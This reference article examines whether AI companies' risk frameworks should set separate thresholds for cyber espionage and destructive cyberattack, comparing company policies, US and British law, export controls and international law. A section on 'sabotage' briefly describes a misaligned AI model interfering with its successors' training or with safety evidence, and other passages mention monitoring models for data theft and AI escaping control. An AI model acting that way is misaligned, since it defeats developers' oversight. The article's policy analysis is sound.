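# Should AI risk frameworks set separate thresholds for cyber espionage and destructive cyberattack?

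## Spying and sabotage by computer, and what a threshold is for

AI risk frameworks are documents in which the developers of the most advanced AI models, or the governments that regulate those developers, set out how they will recognise a dangerous model and what they will do about it. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The dangers these frameworks most often cover include help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

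The word "cyberattack" usually covers both breaking into computers to steal information and breaking in to do damage. Most frameworks set one threshold for both. Few people have argued directly about whether there should be two, so the answer has to come largely from related work on the law of cyber operations, model testing and safeguard design.

### Three kinds of operation

Intelligence collection means entering or monitoring a computer system to copy information from it while leaving the system working. The US military calls this computer network exploitation. Destructive effects are the disruption, degradation or destruction of systems, data, or the physical processes that computers run, and the military calls causing them computer network attack. In his 2014 essay *Computer Network Exploitation vs. Computer Network Attack*, the security writer Schneier describes exploitation as spying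 and attack as whatever aims to destroy or incapacitate an enemy's networks, including sabotage. "Sabotage" here means destructive effects that people direct.

Neither definition has a clear boundary. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter of a 2009 report for American policymakers, also counts altering information and deceiving a system as attack. An intruder who quietly changes the blood types in a hospital's records has therefore attacked the hospital, even though every machine still runs. Spies, meanwhile, often do some damage while gaining access to the information they collect. Brown (2015), in *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*, notes that they may have to weaken a system's security software or alter its operating system before they can copy anything. The American definition of exploitation allows for this by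 including "enabling operations" as well as the collection itself. Defining spying as intrusion that does no harm would exclude much real spying.

The third kind is preparation for attack, which means breaking into a system now to do damage later. The military calls it operational preparation of the environment. Brown, a former senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, places it between espionage and attack and compares it to planting explosives for future use. When Anthropic (2026) launched a programme in October for the defenders of power grids and water systems, it said that state-sponsored adversaries had spent years gaining footholds in exposed systems so they could disrupt them.

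### One intrusion, three purposes

Suppose hackers working for a government target a foreign railway company that carries passengers and also moves tanks and ammunition for its country's army. Brown divides any cyber operation into five steps: identification, penetration, presence, exploitation and harm. The hackers go through them in order.

It first finds the railway's systems and picks out the ones with weaknesses (identification). It gets into one and gains an administrator's powers (penetration). It makes sure it can come back after the company updates its software or changes its passwords (presence). Then it gathers freight lists, staff emails, and a description of how the signalling computers connect to everything else (exploitation).

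At this point, the operation could still serve different purposes. If the government wants to know where the army is moving, it reads the freight lists, and the operation is intelligence collection. If it wants to stop the trains, the team uses the same administrator's powers to erase the schedules or shut down the signals. If it wants to be able to stop the trains in a future crisis, the team keeps its access and does nothing further.

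Brown claims that penetration, presence and exploitation may be exactly the same in a spying operation and an aggressive one, and that the two can be told apart only once the harm occurs. He uses "harm" broadly, to include the shift in advantage when one state learns another's secrets. These steps can be the same because an account that can read and copy every file can usually delete them as well.

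The National Academies chapter reaches the same conclusion by listing parts instead of steps. An attack needs a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload, which is what the intruder does once inside. The chapter compares these to a filing cabinet with a poor lock, a path to the room, and what the burglar does with the papers. Exploitation needs the same three things and differs only in the payload, as when a burglar copies the papers instead of burning them.

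Schneier points out that a company or government that finds foreign software on its network often cannot tell whether the software only eavesdrops or could also be triggered to do damage. He also quotes a 2011 European Union policy document on the point that attack requires exploitation (spying). The dependence runs mostly one way. A team can steal freight lists without knowing how to stop a train, but to stop a particular train it has to spy first to learn how the signals work.

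An intruder's purpose can also change partway through an operation. In the 2014 intrusion at Sony, the attackers took a very large amount of data, then used the same malicious software to delete data and make much of the rest inaccessible. Brown asks readers to imagine the FBI in Sony's place. If it had caught the intruders early, it would have seen an ordinary espionage case.

Spying and sabotage can sometimes be told apart before the last step, however, as Brown's own cases show. One clue is the target. The computers that run a water works or a power station hold little worth stealing except to someone planning to attack them, so a lasting presence there suggests preparation, although thieves also use poorly defended control systems as a way into other networks. The tools can also indicate the purpose. Malicious software that spread through US military networks in 2008 was built to find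 and send back information, and there were no reports that it could damage anything, so Brown sees little chance that the Pentagon could have misread its purpose. Behaviour is another clue, because spies need to stay unnoticed and, according to the National Academies chapter, attackers often care much less about secrecy.

All of these clues come from an operation already under way. A developer deciding whether its new model is dangerous has only a list of things the model can do, with no target or malicious software to examine. If most of that list consists of finding weaknesses, getting in and staying in, the developer is like someone watching the railway team at step three.

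Brown and Schneier agree on how the operations work but disagree about what follows. Schneier concludes that cyber espionage is a form of cyberattack, and wants governments to treat both as offensive military action needing approval at the highest level. Brown keeps the two separate because international law does not address espionage, while the UN Charter prohibits the use of force. Brown (2016), the later journal version of the argument, proposes a method for categorizing operations correctly so that states can respond properly. Neither author was writing about AI models, but a framework with a single cyber threshold fits better with Schneier's view, and a framework with two would need something like Brown's.

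### What a threshold does

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability that triggers further assessment or stronger safeguards. A complete threshold includes a threat model, the level of ability, a test, and a required response.

A threat model describes who might use an AI model to cause harm, what harm they might cause, and how. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which surveys practice among the large American developers that make up this industry body, describes two ways of building one. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how an AI model might help cause it, or they can start with what models can do and ask what harm might follow. The Forum recommends combining the two. Either way, the analysis has to end in severe harm, meaning the level of death,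 injury or loss that the framework is concerned with. There is no common figure for that level, although the Forum mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates the other parts with an example from outside cyber. The level of ability is reached when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The response includes automatic filters on the model's answers, exemptions for trusted users, and precautions against theft of the model itself. The test is the least specific part. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it relies on reasoned argument instead. An auditor should expect to find the same gap elsewhere, because describing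 a worrying ability is far easier than deciding which exercise and what score would demonstrate it.

The Forum calls this arrangement "if-then". If a model reaches the level, the developer must carry out the response. This spares the developer from building expensive safeguards for abilities that no model has, and leaves it less room to improvise once a model has them. In cyber, the response can already be substantial. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and security professionals who want fewer restrictions apply for one of three tiers of access.

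Most thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it. The same model can therefore exceed a threshold for one attacker but not another. A model that gets attackers into the railway's network gives a lot of uplift to a novice who could never have entered it alone, but almost none to a state agency that has been inside for years.

Uplift also depends on the baseline, and companies choose different ones. METR quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats, which compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Microsoft, by the Frontier Model Forum's account, compares its models with whatever tools exist at the time. With a moving baseline, each new model can add only a little to the ones before it, so that no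 single model crosses the threshold but the total danger still grows. The Forum calls this weakness "risk creep." Two cyber thresholds with different baselines would be hard to compare, so anyone who writes a pair should set a common baseline first.

Some frameworks use an outcome threshold instead, which names a harmful scenario and asks how much the model would contribute to it. Meta takes this approach, asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Here are two invented wordings for the railway:

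- Capability threshold: the model can gain administrator's control of a well-defended company network without human help.
- Outcome threshold: the model would enable a small group to halt a country's rail freight for a week, which the group could not otherwise do.

The first would apply to a model that is useful to either spies or saboteurs, because both need that control. The second concerns only saboteurs. An outcome threshold separates the two hazards almost automatically, since the damage is part of its definition. A capability threshold separates them only if whoever writes it can find an ability that only one kind of intruder needs.

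The drawback is that an assessor can watch a model try to take over a test network, but has to estimate whether a takeover would stop freight for a week. Capability thresholds are the most common kind for roughly this reason, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Capabilities are easier to measure than the risk itself, and more closely related to it than the amount of computing power used to train a model.

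The terminology is unsettled. The Forum's later report uses "outcome-focused thresholds" in a different sense, as another name for the check on whether a model that has crossed a capability threshold is safe enough to release with its safeguards in place.

### The other meaning of "sabotage"

AI companies' policies mostly use "sabotage" to mean something other than destructive cyberattack. In Anthropic's policy, the saboteur is the AI system itself. The concern is a model that has goals its developer did not intend, has access to sensitive systems, and is heavily relied on by companies. Such a model might interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe. The "Sabotage Risk Report" that Anthropic (2026) published in February on its model Claude Opus 4.6 is part of its work on misaligned models.

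A section on sabotage in a company's framework is therefore not evidence that the company has a threshold for destructive cyberattack. Drafters of a new threshold would do better to write "destructive effects" or specify who commits the sabotage.

### Four tests for a separate threshold

The tests below are this reference's own. They do not come from any company's policy or any published author.

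1. Do the two hazards cause different harm? If stolen information and damaged systems lead to losses of the same kind and size, there is little reason to tolerate more ability in one than in the other.
2. Can a model be good at one and poor at the other? If every model that can spy well can also destroy well, both thresholds will be crossed on the same day.
3. Can tests show the difference? A developer might believe that its model is a capable spy and a clumsy saboteur, but a threshold that rests on this belief is no use to an auditor unless some evaluation can bear it out.
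4. Would the response differ? There has to be some possible model that the developer would treat differently because the thresholds are separate.

A split can pass the first three tests and still fail the last. Suppose a company writes one threshold for intelligence collection and another for destructive effects, but attaches the same filters, access rules and security to both. A single threshold that a model crosses by having either capability would trigger the same safeguards, so the second threshold is only a label.

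The difference in response can be small and still change what happens to a model. A company might apply the same safeguards at a lower level of ability for destructive effects, so that some models would cross one threshold and not the other. It might refuse unvetted users any help with operational technology, the computers that control physical processes, while still answering questions about office networks. It might promise to warn electricity companies before a release.

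Separate headings in a safety report can show an auditor that a company tested for theft but not for damage. However, a company can use two headings without setting two thresholds, and a second threshold that triggers nothing new may lead readers to believe in a protection that does not exist.

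## What AI companies' cyber thresholds cover

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the wording that six of the largest American developers used in January 2026. All six treat cyber as one category of danger, and none sets separate thresholds for intelligence collection and destructive effects. But their wording varies considerably, and some of it covers one hazard better than the other.

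Two imaginary models can help show which hazards a threshold covers. The spying model can break into a well-defended network with little human help, stay unnoticed for months, and find and copy valuable files, but it cannot explain how to stop a train. The damage model can explain how to make railway signals or a power station fail, but it cannot help anyone gain control of them. Real models are unlikely to be so lopsided, but if only one of these two would cross a threshold, that threshold covers only espionage or only destructive attack.

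### Thresholds that name no purpose

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the upper level, Critical, if, with the right tools, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them) in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can invent a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish when given only a goal.

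Neither level's definition refers to the intruder's goal. The spying model would be High because it automates cyber operations, and it would also be Critical if it found its own zero-days to get in. The damage model might not reach either level, because it finds no flaws and runs no operations. An assessor could call it High only by arguing that knowledge of industrial equipment is one of the bottlenecks. That argument is reasonable, but it is not part of OpenAI's definition.

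OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* describes two kinds of High model in similar terms. The first can develop working zero-day exploits. The second, as the news site TechInformed paraphrases it, can meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into enterprise or industrial networks. This second description fits both espionage, where stealth matters more, and sabotage, where industrial networks matter more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rates the company's Astra model Critical because it can find and exploit unknown flaws.

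OpenAI separates theft from damage when it monitors its own models at work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automated monitors that look for unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour, among other things. A monitor can detect whether a model copies a file or deletes it, but an assessor applying a threshold has to judge the model before it has done either. In the same August statement, OpenAI promises changes to the Preparedness Framework, so an auditor should check that the April 2025 definitions still apply.

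Amazon's threshold is narrower. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model crosses it by materially helping a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's grasp of offensive cyber work, to find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The damage model does not cross this threshold. The spying model crosses it if it discovers new vulnerabilities, but it could be very good at espionage and stay below the threshold if it relied on known vulnerabilities and stolen passwords.

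Meta uses outcome thresholds, but its first two do not separate espionage from destructive attack, because the outcome in each is a break-in. Cyber 1 is the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them. Either would be enough for espionage. Cyber 3 covers a specific harm, widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which is neither espionage nor sabotage. It shows that a company can give one kind of cyber harm its own entry. These entries are from Meta's earlier framework, and the company issued a newer one in 2026.

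All of these thresholds cover spying because they cover breaking into computer systems. None of them covers the work that only spies do, such as searching millions of stolen emails for the few that matter, so a model that excelled at that work but was useless at breaking in would not cross any of them.

### The word "destructive"

Anthropic's earlier policy specified destructive attacks. The version reproduced by the Frontier Model Forum covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and orchestrating large network intrusions that are hard to detect.

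The examples fit the definition badly. A spy might do all three, and a large, undetected intrusion is close to a description of espionage. An auditor who relies on the word "destructive" will conclude that the spying model falls outside the threshold, however capable it is, while one who relies on the examples will conclude that it falls inside. The clause doesn't settle which reading is right. A threshold for destructive effects alone needs examples that apply to sabotage but not to espionage, such as halting a physical process.

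Microsoft's High level covers help to people of low or medium skill in conducting "highly disruptive or destructive cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure". Its Critical level, which is above High, does not mention disruption or destruction. A model reaches Critical if it meaningfully helps a low-skilled person identify and exploit major vulnerabilities, or if it enables a well-resourced expert to carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets. Read literally, these definitions put a model that helps only with espionage in Critical even though it does not meet High, while a model that helps only with destructive attacks may reach High but cannot reach Critical.

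Microsoft probably did not intend this. It more likely assumed that any model able to exploit major vulnerabilities could also help to do serious damage with them. That may well be true of real models, but an advocate of two thresholds would dispute this assumption, and it is not explicit in the wording.

The Forum also uses "destructive" loosely. It first describes the industry's shared concern as models that help people with limited expertise conduct "sophisticated" cyberattacks, and a few paragraphs later as models that help non-experts conduct "destructive" ones. The first phrase includes espionage and the second leaves it out, yet the Forum presents both as the same consensus. Its advice on threat models lists economic damage from data breaches beside destructive attacks on infrastructure as examples of the most severe outcomes. The word "destructive" in a company's framework is therefore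 weak evidence that the company decided to exclude espionage, since it may have used the word to mean "serious".

A single threshold can cover both espionage and destructive attack without this confusion. METR's template for developers sets the unacceptable level at a model that can, by itself, carry out attacks of the scale and sophistication typical of states, for no more than human experts would cost. The template's reasons for this threshold include "large-scale data theft" as well as damage to critical infrastructure and widespread disruption, so a company that uses this language explicitly includes theft among the harms it is guarding against.

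### How large the harm must be

Most frameworks also limit themselves to harm above a certain size, and this can exclude espionage even where the description of the ability includes it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks an area of capability closely, and prepares safeguards for it, only if the area meets five criteria:

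- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm would reach the severe level.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- The harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure can prevent it after the event.

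Stopped trains and failed power stations easily meet the last criterion. It is harder to judge whether stolen secrets do. A stolen password does no harm if its owner changes it in time. A stolen list of informants may lead to deaths within days, unless the government that employs them gets them out first. Nobody can take back the stolen design of a fighter aircraft, but the harm might come ten years later, in a war that may never happen, and the owner can change the design before then. Whether such a theft is irremediable depends on whether a remedy has to reverse the theft or only limit the resulting harm, which OpenAI's definition does not specify.

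Espionage is also hard to count as "net new". Governments were stealing secrets on a large scale well before 2021, so a model would meet that criterion only if it made the theft much larger or cheaper, or enabled people who could not do it before.

OpenAI's thresholds still cover the spying model, because the criteria apply to cybersecurity as a whole. The area needs only one plausible route to severe harm to qualify, and OpenAI warns that people hacking military or industrial systems could cause a catastrophe. Once the area qualifies, the High and Critical definitions apply to every kind of intrusion, including spying.

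A split could therefore weaken the protection against espionage. As a separate category, espionage would have to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. If it failed one, it could drop to a Research Category, where OpenAI mainly commits to studying the danger, developing tests and sharing findings. Something similar happened when the 2025 version of the framework divided an earlier category, model autonomy, into three parts. OpenAI kept closely tracking the ability of AI to improve itself, but made long-range autonomy and self-replication Research Categories. OpenAI said it separated self-improvement because it presents a distinct risk and needs different evaluations. Anyone asking OpenAI to divide cyber would presumably have to show the same two things.

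Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) bases its one cyber threshold almost entirely on the size of the harm. A model reaches the threshold by providing enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The previous version, from September 2025, had the same wording. The damage model would cross this threshold if it helped attackers enough. For the spying model, an assessor must also decide whether quietly copying files is a "high impact" attack and whether the losses could be severe, and the threshold includes no figure to decide by.

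Version 3.1 of Google's framework also introduced a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for significant but not severe harm. Google has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for AI systems that might escape human control. It has not set one for cyber, but says it may add more. If Google decided that espionage usually causes significant but not severe harm, it could add a Tracked Capability Level for espionage without changing the framework's structure.

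### Cyber thresholds in a second document

Some developers now publish a second framework alongside their voluntary one because of new laws. An auditor who reads only the better-known document can miss a cyber threshold or find an outdated one.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The newer document sets a much lower bar for harm. The harms it covers include any single incident to which a model contributes materially and which causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. The lower figure makes espionage easier to include, because one large theft could plausibly cost a billion dollars. However, the words "single incident" make espionage harder to include, because if spies take designs from forty companies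 over three years, it is unclear whether that is one incident or forty.

OpenAI's document has three cyber tiers. The top one repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. The middle one resembles High but specifies that the uplift goes to "small organizations". Its examples include models capable of "long-running stealthy or short-running aggressive, goal oriented campaigns", and models that operate consistently enough "to scale damage or avoid discovery". This is the closest any of these companies comes to describing the two kinds of operation, since spies usually want to stay hidden for a long time, while saboteurs can be quick and noisy. But either ability is enough to place a model in this tier, so the distinction clarifies what the tier covers without changing the response.

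Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in effect since July, has no cyber threshold. Its table has four entries: help in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help in making new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in important fields. Neither the spying model nor the damage model would cross any of these thresholds. The policy concerns the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic addresses the lower harm figures in laws such as California's in separate compliance documents.

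Anthropic released one of those documents, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before the Californian law took effect on January 1, 2026. According to its announcement, the framework sorts models into tiers and covers "cyber offense", a term broad enough to include both espionage and destructive attack. The announcement does not define the tiers, and an auditor would need those definitions to know whether theft and damage count equally. It also lists "AI sabotage", which again means harmful acts by an AI system itself.

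Anthropic has restricted a model over its cyber abilities even though its voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic did not release the model generally. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the company as saying that this decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. People outside the company could see the precaution, but the policy stated no level of ability they could check it against.

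When Anthropic later proposed regulation for the whole industry, it listed "large-scale cyber vulnerability discovery" among four catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web. The company has now described its cyber concern as destructive attack, cyber offence and vulnerability discovery. Of these, only destructive attack specifies a purpose, and the policy no longer uses that description.

### Whose abilities count

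A threshold based on uplift also has to specify who receives the help. The Frontier Model Forum finds that companies have converged on two concerns: a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack without human involvement. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major sign of danger, and several specify well-protected targets.

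Most frameworks leave out people who are already very good at hacking. The Forum points to advanced persistent threats, the security industry's name for skilled, well-funded groups that often work for governments and may stay inside a network for years. These groups may be able to do the most harm. The Forum suggests two reasons to worry about them less: AI tools may offer them less immediate value, and they may pay more attention to international norms.

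The Forum does not compare espionage with sabotage on this point, but both reasons look weaker for espionage. International norms restrain spying less than destructive attacks, and Brown notes that international law does not address spying. A government therefore has much less reason to hold back from reading another country's freight lists than from stopping its trains.

AI can also save a skilled agency labour, which is easy to overlook if one thinks only about knowledge. A model may teach the team inside the railway's network nothing, but someone has to maintain the team's access, look through what it copies and decide what to take next, and the agency has to repeat this work for every target. If a model does most of this work, the same staff can spy on many more organisations. A threshold about novices would not cover this change, because no novice is involved.

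Stolen secrets also do harm only if someone can use them. A novice can stop the trains by shutting down the signals, without a government's help, but if he steals the army's freight lists, he can only try to sell them, and they become dangerous once another army has them. A threshold about novices does cover the theft of information that is valuable to ordinary criminals, such as bank details and medical records. But the thefts most likely to affect national security are mainly carried out by states, which most thresholds omit.

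The second shared concern, autonomous attack, closes part of this gap, because a model that can run an entire intrusion by itself crosses the threshold whoever uses it. The thresholds can still miss models that make expert teams much faster but don't replace them. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to OpenAI's High level for this reason, arguing that the definition requires "automating" and that AI might give human hackers a massive boost before it automates their work. This reading is slightly too strict, because OpenAI writes "including by automating", which makes automation one example of removing a bottleneck. An assessor could therefore rate a model High for letting an expert team handle ten times as many targets, but the definition does not require assessors to check for that.

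Microsoft is the clearest exception to the omission because its Critical level refers to well-resourced experts. Google does consider state actors, but it does so when deciding how well to protect the model itself from theft.

The Forum's consensus also covers a limited group of companies. The Forum compares the wording of only six of the twelve companies on METR's list, leaving out xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. None of the twelve is Chinese. xAI's Risk Management Framework dates from August 20, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

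### The wording compared

The last two columns are inferences from the wording, and the companies have not endorsed them. The entries for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta date from January 2026.

| Company and document | Wording, in short | Spying model | Damage model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Critical: zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies from start to finish | Covered | Doubtful |
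| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Tier 2: substantial uplift to small organisations, with stealthy and aggressive campaigns as examples. Tier 3: close to Critical | Covered | Doubtful |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Covered only if theft can be high-impact and severe | Covered if the uplift is large enough |
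| Anthropic, earlier Responsible Scaling Policy | Enhances or automates sophisticated "destructive" attacks; examples include hard-to-detect intrusions | Unclear | Covered |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | No cyber threshold | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | "Cyber offense", in tiers | Depends on the tiers | Depends on the tiers |
| Microsoft | High: helps less skilled people conduct disruptive or destructive attacks. Critical: helps novices exploit major vulnerabilities, or experts attack hardened targets | Critical only | High only |
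| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Covered if it finds new flaws | Not covered |
| Meta | Cyber 1: automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. Cyber 2: automated zero-day discovery and exploitation. Cyber 3: large-scale fraud | Covered | Not covered |

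## What laws and government frameworks cover

Governments distinguished spying from damage in their rules on computer systems long before anyone set thresholds for AI models. The distinction appears in criminal codes, international law and orders to government hackers, although it is weaker in rules about tools. Most of the newer rules on AI place both hazards in a single category.

### Orders to government hackers

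The clearest official definitions come from Presidential Policy Directive 20, a secret order on American cyber operations that President Obama issued in October 2012. The Guardian published it in June 2013 after Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked it. The directive defines two terms that closely match intelligence collection and destructive effects. "Cyber collection" is an operation meant primarily to gather intelligence from computers or networks while staying undetected. A "cyber effect" is the manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or destruction of computers, networks, the information on them, or the physical equipment they control.

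The drafters counted steps essential to collection, such as hiding from the target's defences, as collection even if they caused effects. Under this rule, an agency that disables a railway's intrusion alarm to read freight lists is collecting intelligence, but disabling the signals would count as causing an effect.

The directive still required the president's approval for any operation likely to have "significant consequences", even if it only collected information. These consequences included deaths, serious damage to property and retaliation against the United States. The directive therefore had two definitions but applied one test of severity to both, and a company could structure its thresholds the same way. President Trump replaced the directive with a classified one in 2018, so it is no longer policy, but it is still a useful example of drafting.

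US statutes make a related division between intelligence and military activities. The intelligence agencies work mainly under Title 50 of the US Code and the armed forces mainly under Title 10, and different committees of Congress oversee them. Title 50 requires the president to approve covert action in a written finding, but its definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities and activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. In 2018 Congress declared that clandestine military operations in cyberspace, including those that prepare the environment for a later attack, are traditional military activities.

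If the hackers in the railway's network were American, different laws could apply to them depending on their purpose, even if they typed the same commands. The head of US Cyber Command has also run the NSA for most of the time since the command began work in 2010.

### Criminal offences

Criminal codes usually divide computer crime into separate offenses. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that about 80 countries have joined, requires its members to outlaw breaking into a system, intercepting private transmissions, interfering with data, and seriously hindering a system's operation. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and the British Computer Misuse Act of 1990 have similar provisions.

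| Law | Getting in | Taking information | Causing damage | Supplying tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Article 2 | Article 3 for intercepted transmissions; Article 2 for most copying of stored files | Article 4 for data, Article 5 for systems | Article 6, one offence for all four acts |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Paragraph (a)(3), for government computers | (a)(1) for national security secrets, (a)(2) for other information | (a)(5) | (a)(6), for passwords only |
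| Computer Misuse Act | Section 1 | Mostly section 1 | Section 3, and section 3ZA for serious damage | Section 3A, one offence for tools of either kind |

The American statute is the most helpful to someone drafting a threshold because it defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Security specialists usually want to protect integrity (nobody has altered the information), availability (its owner can still use it) and confidentiality, which the definition leaves out. Altering the blood types in a hospital's records is therefore damage under the statute, but copying a whole database without changing anything is not, however valuable the secrets in it.

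American law also sets a much lower maximum sentence for spying than for damage, but only when the stolen information is ordinary. For a first offence, deliberate damage carries up to ten years in prison, or life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death. Obtaining ordinary information carries up to one year, or five in some cases, such as theft for financial gain. Stealing national defence secrets that could harm the United States, and then keeping them or passing them on, also carries up to ten years.

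Britain's National Security Act 2023 has separate offences for obtaining or disclosing protected information for a foreign power and for sabotage for a foreign power, but both carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act makes no such distinction. It covers any unauthorised act on a computer that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. A hacker who copied the names of a country's informants could commit this offence without altering any files, because "damage" here means harm to the country rather than to the computer.

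The rules on tools are a closer analogy for AI models than the rules on acts. Article 6 of the Convention makes it a crime to produce or supply a program designed or adapted primarily for committing any of the four offences, if the supplier intends that use. The Convention defines the four acts separately but has a single offence for the tools, as does British law in section 3A.

### Export controls

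Export controls resemble a capability threshold more than any criminal law does, because officials decide whether a product is dangerous before its buyer uses it. Many Western and allied governments coordinate these controls through the 42-state Wassenaar Arrangement, which added two kinds of cyber product to its control list in December 2013.

One entry covers systems that monitor internet traffic across a large network, which are tools for surveillance and of little use for destruction. The other covers products for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software". To qualify as intrusion software, a program must evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections, and must also do at least one of the following:

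- extract data from the computer, or modify data on it;
- change how a program runs so that it will carry out instructions from outside.

One clause covers both extracting and modifying data, so a tool for copying freight lists and a tool for deleting them fall under the same control. The definition's breadth also alarmed security researchers, who use similar tools to find and fix flaws. In 2017 the group added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents.

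The European Union went further towards a separate rule for spying. Its 2021 regulation on dual-use exports defines "cyber-surveillance items" as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data. Exporters may need a licence for these products, even those not on the control list, if the buyer might use them for internal repression or serious human rights abuses.

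This is the nearest thing in older law to a threshold for espionage alone, and it works because of the words "specially designed". An official can tell what a phone-tapping product is for, but a general-purpose AI model that can both repair databases and break into them has no comparable built-in purpose.

### Spying and damage between states

According to *The Sound of Silence* (Sander, 2019), governments have traditionally made foreign spying a crime at home and declined to discuss whether it is lawful internationally. Some lawyers explain this by arguing that peacetime espionage is lawful because nothing forbids it, while others argue that it breaks general rules but long custom excuses it.

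No general treaty bans peacetime espionage as such. The US State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, has confirmed the American view that customary law contains "no per se prohibition" on it. Sander points out that particular steps in a spying operation may still break other rules. For instance, a spy who enters an embassy's protected archive may violate diplomatic law.

A cyberattack that causes damage can break a much more serious rule, the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of existing law by an international group of experts, concludes that a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would qualify. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, gave examples in a 2012 speech: triggering a nuclear plant meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area, or disabling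 air traffic control so that aircraft crash.

Most damaging operations fall well short of the use of force. Erasing one railway company's files would probably not qualify, and stopping its trains for a day might not either. Governments avoid being specific about the wide range of operations between spying and the use of force. After North Korean hackers damaged Sony's network, President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism", a phrase with no clear legal meaning. In 2018 the British government accused Russia of breaking international law through a series of operations but did not specify which rules or which operations.

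Sander attributes some of this vagueness to what the legal scholar Kubo Mačák calls the "glass house dilemma": powerful states want strict rules to protect themselves, but loose ones so that they can attack others. The law does distinguish spying from damage, but the distinction is less sharp in practice than the definitions suggest, because victims seldom say that a damaging attack was illegal.

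International law has also become less silent on spying since Snowden's disclosures, mainly when the targets are ordinary people. Dilma Rousseff, then Brazil's president, accused the United States of grave human rights violations, and the UN General Assembly passed resolutions on the right to privacy in the digital age. Stealing the medical records of millions of citizens can raise human rights objections that stealing a tank design does not. Anyone who justified a lenient threshold by saying that "espionage is legal" would overlook this part of the law.

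### Whether breaking in is itself a violation

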